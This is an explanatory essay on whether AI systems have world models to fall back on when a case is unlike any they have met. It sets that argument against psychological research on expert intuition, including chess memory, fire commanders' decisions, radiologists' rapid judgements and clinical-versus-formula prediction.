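# Expert intuition and whether AI systems have a world model they can call on

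## The claim and the terms it depends on

Expert intuition is the ability of experienced people to judge a case quickly and as a whole, often without being able to say why. Doctors, firefighters, pilots and chess players all show it. Many of the cognitive scientists, engineers and AI researchers who have compared this ability with machine-learning systems conclude that such systems match patterns much as an intuitive expert does, but have no model of how things work to fall back on when a case is unlike any they have encountered. If they are right, AI systems should do well on ordinary cases and badly on strange ones, and their failures should do the most harm in places like roads and hospitals.

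An invented case shows the difference between the two abilities. A doctor in an emergency department walks past a man of sixty who is grey, sweating and sitting too still. She stops and wheels him into a monitored bay before giving the nurse a reason. This is a gestalt judgement, a fast judgement of a case as a whole, made on grounds the person judging cannot fully state. It works by recognition. She has seen hundreds of very sick people, and his resemblance to them brings the judgement to mind.

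Then the clip on his finger reads an oxygen saturation of 85%, and giving him oxygen through a mask does not raise it. Yet a sample from his artery shows plenty of oxygen dissolved in the blood. She has never met this combination, so she works it out. The dissolved oxygen is high, so his lungs are working. The clip measures the colour of haemoglobin, the protein that carries nearly all the oxygen, so the fault probably lies with the haemoglobin. An hour earlier a colleague numbed the man's throat with an anaesthetic spray, and she remembers that some drugs oxidise the iron in haemoglobin, which then cannot pick up oxygen. She orders the test for oxidised haemoglobin.

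This was analytic reasoning. She worked slowly, step by step, and held in mind intermediate results that she could have reported to a colleague. She reasoned from a mental model, an internal representation of how lungs, blood and drug affect one another. Because she built it for this one patient, it was also an on-demand model.

### The argument and its weak joints

Most versions of the claim follow the steps below, though no single author states it in exactly this form. Here, a rare case is one that seldom appears among the cases a system has learned from, and an out-of-distribution case is one that differs from them in kind.

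1. Much expert judgement is recognition whose grounds experts cannot fully state.
2. When recognition gives out, experts can build a model of the situation and reason with it.
3. Experts handle rare and out-of-distribution cases by building and using such a model.
4. Current AI systems have an equivalent of recognition and no equivalent of this model-building.
5. So current AI systems will fail on cases that an expert would handle.

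Premises 1 and 2 are empirical claims about people that psychologists can test. Whether premise 3 is empirical depends on what "rare" means. If a rare case is one that fits no known pattern, the premise is true by definition, because recognition cannot handle such a case. If "rare" means infrequent, the premise has to be tested, because a doctor who saw one such patient twenty years ago may recognise the next. The truth of premise 4 depends on experiments and on what counts as "an equivalent" and as "a current AI system", and the people who make the claim disagree about both terms.

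The conclusion also depends on model-building being the only way to reach the right answer. The doctor had never seen a case like this one, but medical journals have described the drug reaction many times, and a system trained on those journals might recognise it straight away, without building a model.

### Tacit knowledge

Premise 1 goes back to Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was that people can pick out an acquaintance's face among a thousand strangers but cannot say which features they recognize it by. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people show in what they do but cannot fully, or at all, put into words.

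Experts could explain some of what they leave unsaid, but nobody asked them or it seemed too obvious to mention. If pressed on why she stopped, the doctor might say "his colour" and "he wasn't looking around", and an interviewer who showed her films of other patients would learn more. Experts also have knowledge they cannot put into words, however good the interviewer is. Polanyi's example was riding a bicycle. A physicist can write down how sharply a rider must steer into a fall at a given speed and lean, but most riders have never heard of the formula, and a beginner who memorises it will still fall off. The premise requires only that the expert herself cannot give the full grounds for her judgement. It leaves open whether somebody else, or a machine, could recover them from enough examples.

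In the 1980s, programmers built expert systems by writing down a specialist's knowledge as rules, so the programs lacked any knowledge the specialist could not put into words. One of these systems saved a computer manufacturer tens of millions of dollars a year, as Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) recounts, but the approach declined because someone had to enter every rule, the programs did not learn, and they failed in unforeseen situations.

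### Neural networks, language models and reasoning models

Nobody has to question the specialist to build a neural network. A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes on the result. Training sets the weights. The network produces an output for an example, a procedure compares it with the right output and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and this repeats over a very large number of examples. The trained network may classify X-rays well even though its engineers cannot tell from the weights why it classifies them as it does. In this respect it resembles Polanyi's face-recogniser.

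A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, or token, from the tokens before it. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the training objective as choosing the weights that maximize the sum of log P(x_t | x_<t) over the training text, where P is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. Developers usually train the network further to follow instructions.

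Felin and Holweg (2024) estimate in *Theory Is All You Need* that the models of early 2024 had learned from about 13 trillion tokens. A person reading 9,000 words an hour without a break would need over 164,000 years to read that much. By comparison, a child hears perhaps 36.5 million words in its first five years.

A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. The written steps are called its chain of thought. They look much like the doctor's deliberation about haemoglobin, and one of the main disputes over premise 4 is whether they serve the same function.

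### Rare cases and out-of-distribution cases

The training distribution is the range and frequency of cases from which a system has learned. A rare case lies inside it but seldom comes up. Suppose a certain road situation occurs once in ten million trips and a company trains its system on a million trips. There is about a 90% chance that the data contain no example of it. If there are 100,000 different situations, each equally rare, together they make up 1% of all trips. The system will then meet one of them about every hundred trips, and most of the time it will be a kind that was missing from the training data. These many rare situations are called the long tail, and collecting more data only slowly reduces how many of them are missing.

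An out-of-distribution case differs from the training data in kind, or in how its features combine, and more data of the old sort does not help. In Hoffmann's *'Not on the Best Path'*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gives the example that a network trained on even numbers fails on odd ones. If the task is to repeat the number given, a person sees the rule at once. But every even number in binary ends in 0, so the training cases never show the network what to do with a final 1, and a million more even numbers would not change that.

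Outside such toy problems, it is harder to distinguish rare cases from new ones. A photograph of a stop sign on an advertising board combines two ordinary things, and whether the combination counts as rare or new depends on how finely one describes the training cases. With trillions of tokens of training text, it can be difficult to establish that anything lies outside what the training data covers.

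### Who makes the claim

Mary Cummings, a former fighter pilot who now directs George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre, gave one of the bluntest versions of the claim. In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021), she argues that machine learning "fundamentally lacks" top-down reasoning. Bottom-up processing builds a picture from sensor data, while top-down reasoning fills it in from expectation and experience. When snow covers half a lane marking, for example, a human driver can infer where the rest runs from the part that is visible, but a vision system looks for edges that the snow has hidden. Cummings calls this brittleness, an algorithm's inability to adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. She doubts that engineers can fix it by collecting more examples, because every new sensor and every new condition requires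 another round of data collection.

Her account does not quite fit the numbered argument in two places. First, she says drivers fill in the lane almost instantly, so the vision system lacks something closer to good recognition than to the slow building of a model. Second, her scheme adds a fourth level, expertise, to the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen's three levels of human performance. She places this level above reasoning from mental models, and says experts use quick judgement and intuition when uncertainty is *highest*. If she is right about that, premise 3 is wrong for the hardest cases.

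She also describes a driverless shuttle that met a lorry reversing slowly towards it. The lorry driver expected the shuttle to back up, as a human driver would have, and the two collided. This is a better example of missing understanding, although the shuttle could not reverse, so understanding the driver's intention perfectly would have helped only partly. More recently Cummings has emphasized other problems. She wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that the AI in cars relies on the same statistical guessing as ChatGPT, and in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) she complains that neural networks are unpredictable, since the same question can get different answers.

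In April 2021, a Tesla owner posted a video of his car stopping for no visible reason near a roadside billboard with a photograph of an officer holding up a stop sign, as Huckins (2024) reports in *GPT-4 is all talk and not much understanding, says this AI expert*. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opens her *Science* article, *AI’s challenge of understanding the world* (2023), with this incident. She writes that current systems seem to lack "rich internal models of the world", meaning abstract models that reflect the causes of events. People use such models to predict the results of actions, plan in unfamiliar situations and imagine what would have happened otherwise. Her test for having such a model is behavioural. At a meeting covered in Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding*, she said that understanding comes down to reliability and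 "doing the right thing in a new situation".

As evidence for premise 4, the billboard example has the same problem as the snow example. A human driver recognizes a billboard at a glance, without reasoning about advertising. Mitchell would probably reply that the driver's glance is good because it draws on a model of roads and pictures, but that starts to blur the distinction between recognition and model-building in premises 1 and 2.

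Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, who write on business strategy, argue that AI predicts from past data and is "largely backward-looking and imitative", while people form causal theories and run experiments to produce new data. Their extended example is heavier-than-air flight, which people believed in before the evidence supported it. They disagree with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who in 2018 found it hard to imagine that, given enough data, anything would remain that only humans can do. Much of their case rests on the large, well-documented difference between how machines and children learn language. But that difference concerns the input to learning, and we can't infer from it what a network computes once it has learned. They are also more interested in new ideas than in emergencies, so even if they are right about invention, a system could lack it and still cope with an unusual patient.

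Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, makes a narrower claim. He told an audience in Paris in September 2026 that language models are not a viable path to humanlike intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026). In October, The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) reports, he granted that they excel at coding and mathematics, which he regards as predictable sequences, but said that the physical world is harder. He pointed out that no robot can yet do what a ten-year-old does untrained, and that no car drives itself everywhere, though a teenager learns to drive in hours. He wants systems with a world model, by which he means a component that takes the present state of the world and a possible action and predicts the resulting state. Alaswad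 and colleagues write this as s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t). LeCun proposes an architecture called JEPA, which his company AMI Labs is developing and which is also a learned system. So he accepts something like premise 4 for language models but not for machine learning as a whole, and he has a commercial stake in the alternative.

Marcus defines a world model as a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation of a set of entities in some slice of the world, which is something like a database. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, Marcus (2025) argues that language models have none. His best illustration is chess. ChatGPT correctly explained to him that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but made that move in an actual game. He also reported illegal moves from the reasoning model o3, and in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications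 of the ACM, he extended the criticism to reasoning models in general. These examples come from the models of mid-2025, and they show unreliable use of the rules more clearly than the total absence of a world model. His definition is also demanding, because if a world model must be an explicit structure that an engineer can point to, a plain neural network fails almost by definition, however it behaves.

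Marcus's preferred design, described in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, leaves pattern recognition to neural networks and gives planning and reasoning to classical programs. By November 2026 he was saying that AI companies had quietly adopted it. In an interview that Infobae summarises and partly disputes, he says that since late 2023 they have surrounded their language models with ordinary software (the "harness", which runs tools, keeps notes and checks results) while publicly crediting their systems' performance to bigger networks. The secrecy charge is weak, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both published articles on building harnesses. Marcus calls these additions patches and wants to start from scratch. But his observation shows that premise 4 makes a different claim depending on whether "current AI system" means the network alone or the network with its harness,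 and the second claim is quite possibly false.

### The opposing view

The best-known reply comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, in an interview that Mitchell quotes. He said that a large network that learns to predict the next word in many different texts is learning a world model, because "this text is actually a projection of the world". A world model, in his sense, is a compressed, usable representation of the people and things the text is about.

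We can fill in the reasoning. People write about a world in which things happen for reasons, and there are far too many possible texts for a network to store the continuation of each. N1's *Zašto umjetna inteligencija ne može "razmišljati" poput ljudi*, a Croatian version of an article from The Conversation, uses the sentence "A hand hits a cup standing near the edge of the table. The cup…". A network could finish this from memory of similar sentences, but it will do better when the cup is glued down, full, or on a ship if it represents cups, tables and falling. Training rewards better prediction, so as prediction improves, the network should come to represent what produces the text. On this view, premise 4 is false, or will become false, without anyone programming in a model.

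Mitchell accepts part of this. She describes an experiment in which a network that learned only from lists of moves in the board game Othello came to represent the positions of the pieces. She calls the result a proof of principle, with a "chasm" between it and a model of the real world. Alaswad and colleagues also concede that language models represent some states and spatial relations internally. They object that nothing in the training objective forces those representations to be causally consistent, and that many different states of the world can produce the same sentence, so text alone may not settle which state produced it. They also tested programs on a new game with rules written in ordinary language. Programs that had trained on the game and were given its exact state won about 79% of the time, while language models working from the text won 11%. Because the trained programs had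 both the exact state and practice at the game, the test can't separate the effects of the two.

Another reply is that people may not have world models in any strict sense either. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, suspects that they have "complicated messy thought patterns" that sometimes approximate one. If so, premise 2 describes an ideal that experts only sometimes reach, and a network with messy patterns might differ from them only in degree. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, survey a heated dispute over whether large language models understand anything "in any humanlike sense".

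Sutskever's argument is weakest for rare cases. Training lowers the *average* error, and a kind of case that makes up one ten-millionth of the data has roughly that much weight in the average. A rule of thumb that fails only on those cases therefore barely raises the average error. So the pressure towards a real model of what produces the data is strong where cases are common, or where one mechanism explains both common and rare cases, and weak where a rare case has its own mechanism.

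## How experts recognise what to do, and when their judgement is reliable

Premise 1 is that much expert judgement is recognition, and that experts cannot fully explain what it is based on. Psychologists have tested this most closely in chess, where players have numerical ratings and an experimenter can control exactly what they see.

### Chess masters and chunks

In work first published in 1946, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked strong and weak chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. The masters considered about as many moves as the weaker players and looked about as far ahead. But they thought of good moves early, while the weaker players spent their time working out the consequences of bad ones. De Groot found a much clearer difference when he tested memory. After looking at an unfamiliar position for five seconds or less, grandmasters and masters could put 23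 or 24 of its 25 pieces back on the right squares.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player saw a chess position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. With positions of 24 to 26 pieces from the middle of real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. Some of these positions came from the middle of an exchange of pieces, and the master complained that he couldn't get the sense of them. On nine new positions without an exchange under way, he got 81% right, which is closer to de Groot's figures.

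Chase and Simon also scattered the pieces from real games at random over the board. All three players now did worse than the beginner had done on real positions, and the master had no advantage. So his advantage on real positions must have come from something he knew about chess, rather than from a better memory in general.

Short-term memory holds only a handful of items at once. In chess, an item can be a single piece or a familiar group of pieces that the player has stored in long-term memory and can recall as a unit. Chase and Simon called such a group a chunk. A master who holds five chunks of four or five pieces each can rebuild a board of more than twenty pieces with no more short-term memory than anyone else has.

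They worked out where each chunk began and ended by timing when players placed the pieces. Players placed pieces in bursts, with less than two seconds between pieces and longer pauses between bursts. Pieces in the same burst tended to defend each other, stand side by side or share a colour, while pieces separated by a long pause had such relations little more often than chance. In a second task, players copied a board that stayed in view, and the pieces they placed after a single glance had much the same relations as those in a burst. Over three quarters of the master's chunks belonged to three standard types: chains of pawns, castled kings with their defenders, and clusters of same-coloured pieces such as paired rooks.

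If short-term memory is the same for everyone, the master should have recalled bigger chunks but no more of them, and this prediction failed. The first chunk he placed was bigger, averaging 3.8 pieces against the beginner's 2.4, but he also recalled nearly eight chunks per position, against about five. The sample was also very small, with three players and only one master.

### What later work found on scrambled boards

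Stronger chess players recall random positions slightly better than weaker players do, although textbooks later presented the scrambled-board result as a general law that experts lose their advantage when the material is random. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments that had used random positions, and the strongest group recalled more than the weakest in 12 of them. The exception was Chase and Simon's own study. Most of the experimenters had missed the effect because it is small and they had tested few players. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten points out of eleven against the weaker player. Players rated 400 points higher recalled about one more piece from a random board and about five more from a real one.

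The data on wrongly placed pieces gave no sign that stronger players simply guessed more often. Gobet and Simon's explanation is that scattering the pieces sometimes produces a familiar small group by accident, and a player who has stored more groups notices more of them. Their computer simulation, which learned such groups from game positions, showed the same effect. Gobet and Waters later tested 36 players and still found an effect of skill when they randomised which pieces were on the board as well as where they stood.

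The same holds outside chess. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) combines 55 experiments on subjects such as music, programming and sport. Experts remembered more of the random material in 49 of them. The correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, which fell to 0.29 after correcting for journals' tendency to leave out small studies with weak results.

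Experts remember slightly more of a scrambled board than novices do. Since a scrambled board has no whole to take in, they must have small parts stored in memory. This gives a reason to doubt that the mind processes a case without breaking it into parts, as some theorists infer from the fact that a person making a gestalt judgement takes in the case as a whole. Experts may also use larger structures when the board makes sense, and Sala and Gobet think they do.

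### Intuition as recognition

Simon drew a general account of intuition from this work. In his account, the situation provides a cue, the cue gives the expert access to information in memory, and the information provides the answer. He concluded that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, by Kahneman and Klein, quotes and endorses this definition. A nurse who sees that a baby is gravely ill is doing the same kind of thing as a small child who sees that an animal is a dog.

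In its simplest form, the account treats expertise as a large store of patterns, each linked to an action that is often good when the pattern is present. Gobet and Chassy, in *Expertise and Intuition*, give the example of a chess player who has learned to consider attacking with a bishop sacrifice when the pawns near the king are arranged in a certain way. Somebody once had to work this out slowly, but a player who has learned it thinks of the sacrifice on seeing the pawns. Chase and Simon estimated that a master has 50,000 to 100,000 such patterns, which take roughly a decade of serious play to build up.

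Speed chess suggests that much of a master's strength comes from recognition. Players have about 5 seconds per move, compared with about 180 in standard chess. In a study by Burns that Gobet and Chassy report, performance in speed chess shared 81% of its variance with standard chess ratings, so most of the difference between players remains when they have almost no time to calculate. In another study, a grandmaster solved nearly half of a set of chess problems within ten seconds, while a weak club player solved fewer than one in twenty.

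The original chunking theory could not explain two findings about chess masters. They can recall several boards seen one after another, which should exceed a short-term memory of a few chunks. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Templates in Chess Memory*, showed players up to five positions for five seconds each. Recall fell as the number of boards rose, but experts still remembered more pieces than the theory could account for. *Five Seconds or Sixty?* notes that masters also forget surprisingly little when given another task straight after seeing a board, although that task should clear short-term memory.

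Gobet and Simon therefore added a larger structure, the template. A template is a chunk that has grown, through long experience with one type of position, into a fixed core with slots around it. The core might be the dozen pieces that nearly always stand on the same squares after a particular opening. The slots hold details that vary, such as the queen's position. Because the template is already in long-term memory, a master can fill its slots in seconds and retain their contents despite seeing a second board or doing a distracting task. A template can also include plans and typical moves for the whole type of position. This helps answer an objection from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart that a board with many chunks would bring many moves to mind and give the player no way to choose between them.

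### How fire commanders decide

Unlike chess players, commanders of firefighting crews don't have the whole problem in front of them. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues studied how these commanders make decisions. The researchers expected a commander under time pressure to compare just two options, but most commanders reported thinking of only one. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making.

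1. The commander recognises the situation as one of a familiar type. This tells him which cues matter, what to expect next and what he can hope to achieve.
2. The same recognition brings a usual course of action to mind.
3. If there is any doubt about the action, he imagines carrying it out here, and watches for the point where it goes wrong. Klein calls this mental simulation.
4. If the action works in imagination, he gives the order. If it has a flaw, he changes it. If he can't easily repair it, he goes on to the next most plausible action and imagines that.

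Klein's 1998 book *Sources of Power* describes a case where the commander hardly needs the last two steps. He arrives at a four-storey apartment building after a report of fire in the basement, and sees nothing from the front. He goes round the side and finds flames climbing the laundry chute. This is a vertical fire, which crews fight by getting above it and spraying down. He sees no smoke outside, so he assumes the fire is new and sends crews to the first and second floors. They report that the fire has already passed those floors. He walks back to the front, sees smoke coming from under the eaves, and switches at once from fighting the fire to getting people out. He never weighs one plan against another. His first assessment included an expectation about how far the fire had climbed, and when the crews' reports contradicted it, he recognised a different situation that called for a different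 action.

In another rescue from the same book, the lieutenant relied more on mental simulation. A woman had fallen or jumped from a highway overpass and lay semi-conscious on the metal supports of a road sign. The lieutenant imagined his crew lifting her in a rescue harness, but saw that her back would bend dangerously. He rejected a second kind of harness for the same reason. Then he imagined using a ladder belt, the strap that holds a firefighter to a ladder. This seemed workable, so he ordered it. But ladder belts are sized for large firefighters in thick coats, and the woman was slight. She slipped through, and the captain of the ladder truck caught her from below.

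The lieutenant came up with his three ideas through recognition and tested them using a mental model of bodies and straps that left out the size of the belt. So even in fast, ordinary expert work, recognition may supply only the ideas to test, and premise 1 describes only part of what these commanders do.

The evidence for the sequence comes largely from interviews after the event. Kahneman and Klein warn that researchers cannot expect people to explain accurately why they made a decision, and a commander may forget an option he rejected in half a second. Laboratory work offers some support. Klein and three colleagues found in 1995 that the first move a chess player thinks of is usually good enough, and Johnson and Raab later found the same for the first option a handball player thinks of.

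### Radiologists at a glance

Experiments with medical images measure the speed of recognition more directly. In 1975 Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine showed ten radiologists a set of chest X-rays, half of them normal, for a fifth of a second each, which is too short for the eyes to move to a second spot. The radiologists still picked out 70% of the abnormal films, compared with 97% when they could look for as long as they liked. Kundel and Nodine concluded that reading a film begins with a global impression, which guides the eyes to the places that need checking.

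A figure of 70% is hard to interpret alone, because a reader who called every film abnormal would score 100%. Karla Evans and colleagues avoided this problem in 2013 by reporting d′, which measures how well people tell abnormal images from normal ones, regardless of how readily they say "abnormal". A d′ of 0 is chance, and a d′ of 1 corresponds to about 69% correct answers if half the images are abnormal and the viewer favours neither answer. Radiologists looked at mammograms, and specialists in cell samples looked at micrographs, for between a quarter of a second and two seconds. The radiologists detected subtle abnormalities with a d′ of about 1 and the cell specialists with about 1.2, while people without the training scored about 0.25, which did not differ reliably from chance.

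Evans and colleagues then gave the experts an empty outline of the image and asked them to mark the abnormality's location. They did no better than chance. The experts had some sense that something was wrong without knowing where, so they could hardly have given reasons for it.

This is among the clearest laboratory examples of gestalt judgement, but it also shows how limited the ability can be when experts rely on a glance alone. An error rate of nearly one in three would be disastrous in a clinic, where radiologists use their first impression and then search the image.

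### How much of the skill is really unsayable

Hatcheries want to know the sex of day-old chicks, and telling males from females was long a standard example of a skill that nobody could put into words. Experts sort about 1,000 chicks an hour, looking at each for less than half a second, and get more than 98% right. People in the trade believed the skill took years of practice to learn.

In 1987 Irving Biederman and Maggie Shiffrar showed people who had never sexed a chick 18 photographs of the part of a chick that sexers examine, including several of rare and difficult forms. The novices got 60.5% right, a little above chance. They then read short instructions, prepared with the help of a very experienced sexer, on how to find one small structure and judge a bulge as male and a flat or hollow shape as female. When they judged the pictures again they got 84% right, about as well as professional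 sexers did on the same photographs. They also began to find the same pictures hard as the professionals did, and the picture-by-picture correlation between the two groups' answers rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

The novices had learned only part of chick sexing. They judged photographs taken in good light, after someone else had held the bird and exposed the right area, and they did not have to sort 1,000 chicks an hour. But the part of the skill that seemed most mysterious, seeing the difference between males and females, was largely a matter of knowing where to look.

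Some nurses in newborn intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1993 study in which Crandall and Getchell-Reiter interviewed these nurses in detail about particular incidents and compiled a list of cues. Some of the cues had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the cues, and the list became the basis of a training programme.

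When an expert says "I just knew", her judgement may still rest on a few cues that a patient interviewer can recover. This is consistent with Premise 1, but both cases count against the stronger claim that nobody could ever state the grounds for such a judgement.

However, a description in words is not always a good substitute for seeing the case. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) describes an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin conditions from a photograph, from an accurate list of everything visible in it, or from the list followed by the photograph. Residents, who were still in training, did better when they read the list first. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list, even when they saw the photograph afterwards. Only some of the listed features mattered to the diagnosis. The experienced doctors seem to have picked these out by habit when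 they looked at a photograph, and the list seems to have disrupted that habit. A complete description of a case therefore doesn't show which parts of it an expert uses.

### The Dreyfus model and its critics

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus explained the same abilities very differently. Simon thought a computer could do what an intuitive expert does. Hubert Dreyfus had argued since the 1970s that the symbol-processing programs of the time could not, because people respond to a situation as a whole rather than building up their response from features and rules. The brothers' model, which they set out at length in the 1980s, has five stages.

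1. A novice follows rules that mention only features anyone can recognise, such as a threshold for a patient's pulse.
2. An advanced beginner has met enough real situations to notice things the rules leave out, such as the sound of an engine under strain.
3. A competent performer chooses a plan, which makes some features important and lets her ignore the rest. She also begins to care how it turns out.
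4. A proficient performer sees at once what kind of situation she is in, but still thinks about what to do.
5. An expert sees what to do as well, and does it.

*The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) adds mastery as a sixth stage, for people who keep experimenting to extend what they can do intuitively. The Dreyfuses saw rules as scaffolding that experts no longer use, even unconsciously. They wrote that when things are going normally, "experts don't solve problems and don't make decisions; they do what normally works".

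Gobet and Chassy agree that experts are fast and fluent and that perception is central, but they think the model conflicts with considerable evidence. Physicists think more abstractly as they gain expertise, whereas the model describes thought becoming more concrete. Expert physicists sort problems by underlying principle, while beginners sort them by surface features. It is also hard to show that the stages exist, because someone can be an expert in one part of a field and much less fluent in another. Chess and Othello programs that relied on search, with no holistic grasp of the position, beat the world champions. Even world-class grandmasters took, on average, four times as many moves as necessary to win with a king and queen against a king and rook.

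The main dispute is over how much experts calculate. The Dreyfuses described an international master who more than held his own at chess against a slightly weaker master while adding up numbers read out to him. They concluded that he did not need conscious analysis. In reply, Gobet and Chassy cite a larger, controlled experiment by Robbins and colleagues, in which players chose substantially worse moves while doing a second task that occupied their attention. Other studies found that players do worse with less time to think, although grandmasters still play very well.

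The brothers' defenders reject this criticism. Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) note that the original book already described a master who examines sequences of moves and then judges the resulting positions intuitively, so that he "puts calculation in the service of intuition". Gobet's own position in *Concepts without intuition lose the game* is similar, as he considers both Dreyfus and the philosophers who stress conscious reasons too extreme.

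Both sides accept that experts use intuition and calculation together, but they still disagree about what the intuition consists of. The Dreyfuses held that a master stores a position as an unanalysable whole. The results on scrambled boards count against that, at least as a complete account. But the Dreyfuses could still be right about what expertise is like for the expert, even if the underlying process uses chunks. They also doubted neural networks. In 1992 Hubert Dreyfus wrote that this approach was "merely getting its deserved chance to fail", but neural networks have since succeeded at recognition.

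### Experts against simple formulas

Another line of research began by counting how often fast, fluent judgement is wrong. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with forecasts by simple statistical formulas. The outcomes included success at college and whether a patient would relapse. The formulas used only part of the information that the clinicians had but were more accurate in almost every study.

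Grove and colleagues published a much larger comparison in 2000, covering 136 studies, most of them in psychology and medicine. Kahneman and Klein report that formulas did better in 63, neither did clearly better in 65, and clinicians did better in 8. The formulas had a large advantage in tasks as different as diagnosing throat infections and predicting who would leave a job.

In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg gave 29 clinicians psychiatric patients' scores on the 11 scales of a personality test and asked them to judge from these whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. The profiles came from 861 patients whom others had diagnosed independently. For each clinician, he then calculated the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced that clinician's judgements, without using the true diagnoses. On new patients, this formula was nearly always more accurate than the clinician it was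 based on.

Some algebra makes this less surprising. Write a clinician's judgement as

J = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₁x₁₁ + e,

where the x's are the test scores, the b's are the weights the clinician seems to give them, and e is whatever is left over. The formula keeps the weighted sum and drops e. If e has nothing to do with the true diagnosis, the clinician's correlation with the truth equals the formula's correlation multiplied by R, the correlation between the formula and the clinician. Suppose that the formula correlates 0.40 with the truth and 0.80 with the clinician. Then the clinician correlates only 0.32 with the truth. The loss comes from inconsistency, because a tired or distracted clinician gives different answers to the same profile.

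But e also contains anything the clinician saw in the overall pattern of scores that a weighted sum can't express. Any real insight of that kind would have helped the clinician be more accurate than the formula. Goldberg's finding means that, for nearly all of his judges on this task, noise reduced accuracy more than such insight improved it.

The clinicians in that study had only a page of numbers. When doctors can also see the patient, the comparison comes out differently. Pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, is a good test because it is dangerous and easy to miss. Doctors can estimate its likelihood from their overall impression, which the medical literature calls gestalt, or from a scoring rule. The Wells score and the revised Geneva score both give points for items such as a fast heartbeat, recent surgery or coughing up blood.

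Doctors' overall judgement, or gestalt, was about as good as two scoring rules at identifying which patients had a clot in a 2011 analysis by Lucassen and colleagues, which pooled 52 studies with more than 55,000 patients. Gestalt correctly flagged 85% of the patients who had a clot and correctly cleared 51% of those who did not. The corresponding figures were 84% and 58% for the Wells score, with a low threshold for flagging, and 91% and 37% for the revised Geneva score.

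In a 2013 study of 1,038 patients, Penaloza and colleagues found that doctors' gestalt identified patients with clots better than the Wells score or the revised Geneva score. Given one randomly chosen patient with a clot and one without, gestalt would rank the patient with the clot higher 81% of the time, compared with 71% for the Wells score and 66% for the revised Geneva score. The Wells score also relies partly on judgement, since one of its two heaviest items gives three points if the doctor thinks a clot is more likely than any other explanation. The revised Geneva score, which came last in this comparison, has no such item.

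### Two conditions for trusting intuition

Meehl's clinicians and Klein's fire commanders all had years of experience and trusted their judgement, but the outcomes were very different. Kahneman, who had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, and Klein, who had documented its successes, set out to explain why. They had expected to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions for reliable intuition.

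Expert judgement is reliable only if the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues. A building about to collapse in a fire very probably gives early signs, and so does a baby with an infection. Public information about a company very probably does not reveal how its shares will do, because if it did, the price would already reflect it. A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker counts as regular because skilled players reliably find the better bets, even though they still lose many of them.

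People also need an adequate chance to learn the cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback. Quick feedback can still mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so his predictions came true because he was spreading the infection himself.

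The conditions explain much of the pattern in the research on formulas. Most of the tasks in which formulas outperformed people offered only weak, noisy cues. A statistical method can detect a weak regularity that a person would miss, and will then apply it the same way every time. Kahneman and Klein add that these studies did not find clinicians overlooking strong, simple cues, which they think people usually find with enough practice and feedback. The doctors who judged the risk of a clot were better placed than Goldberg's clinicians because the body offers better cues and a scan soon shows whether they were right.

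People in most professions judge some tasks well and others badly. James Shanteau reviewed research on many occupations in 1992 and found expertise in test pilots, livestock judges and accountants, and poor performance in stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud much less well. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the norm.

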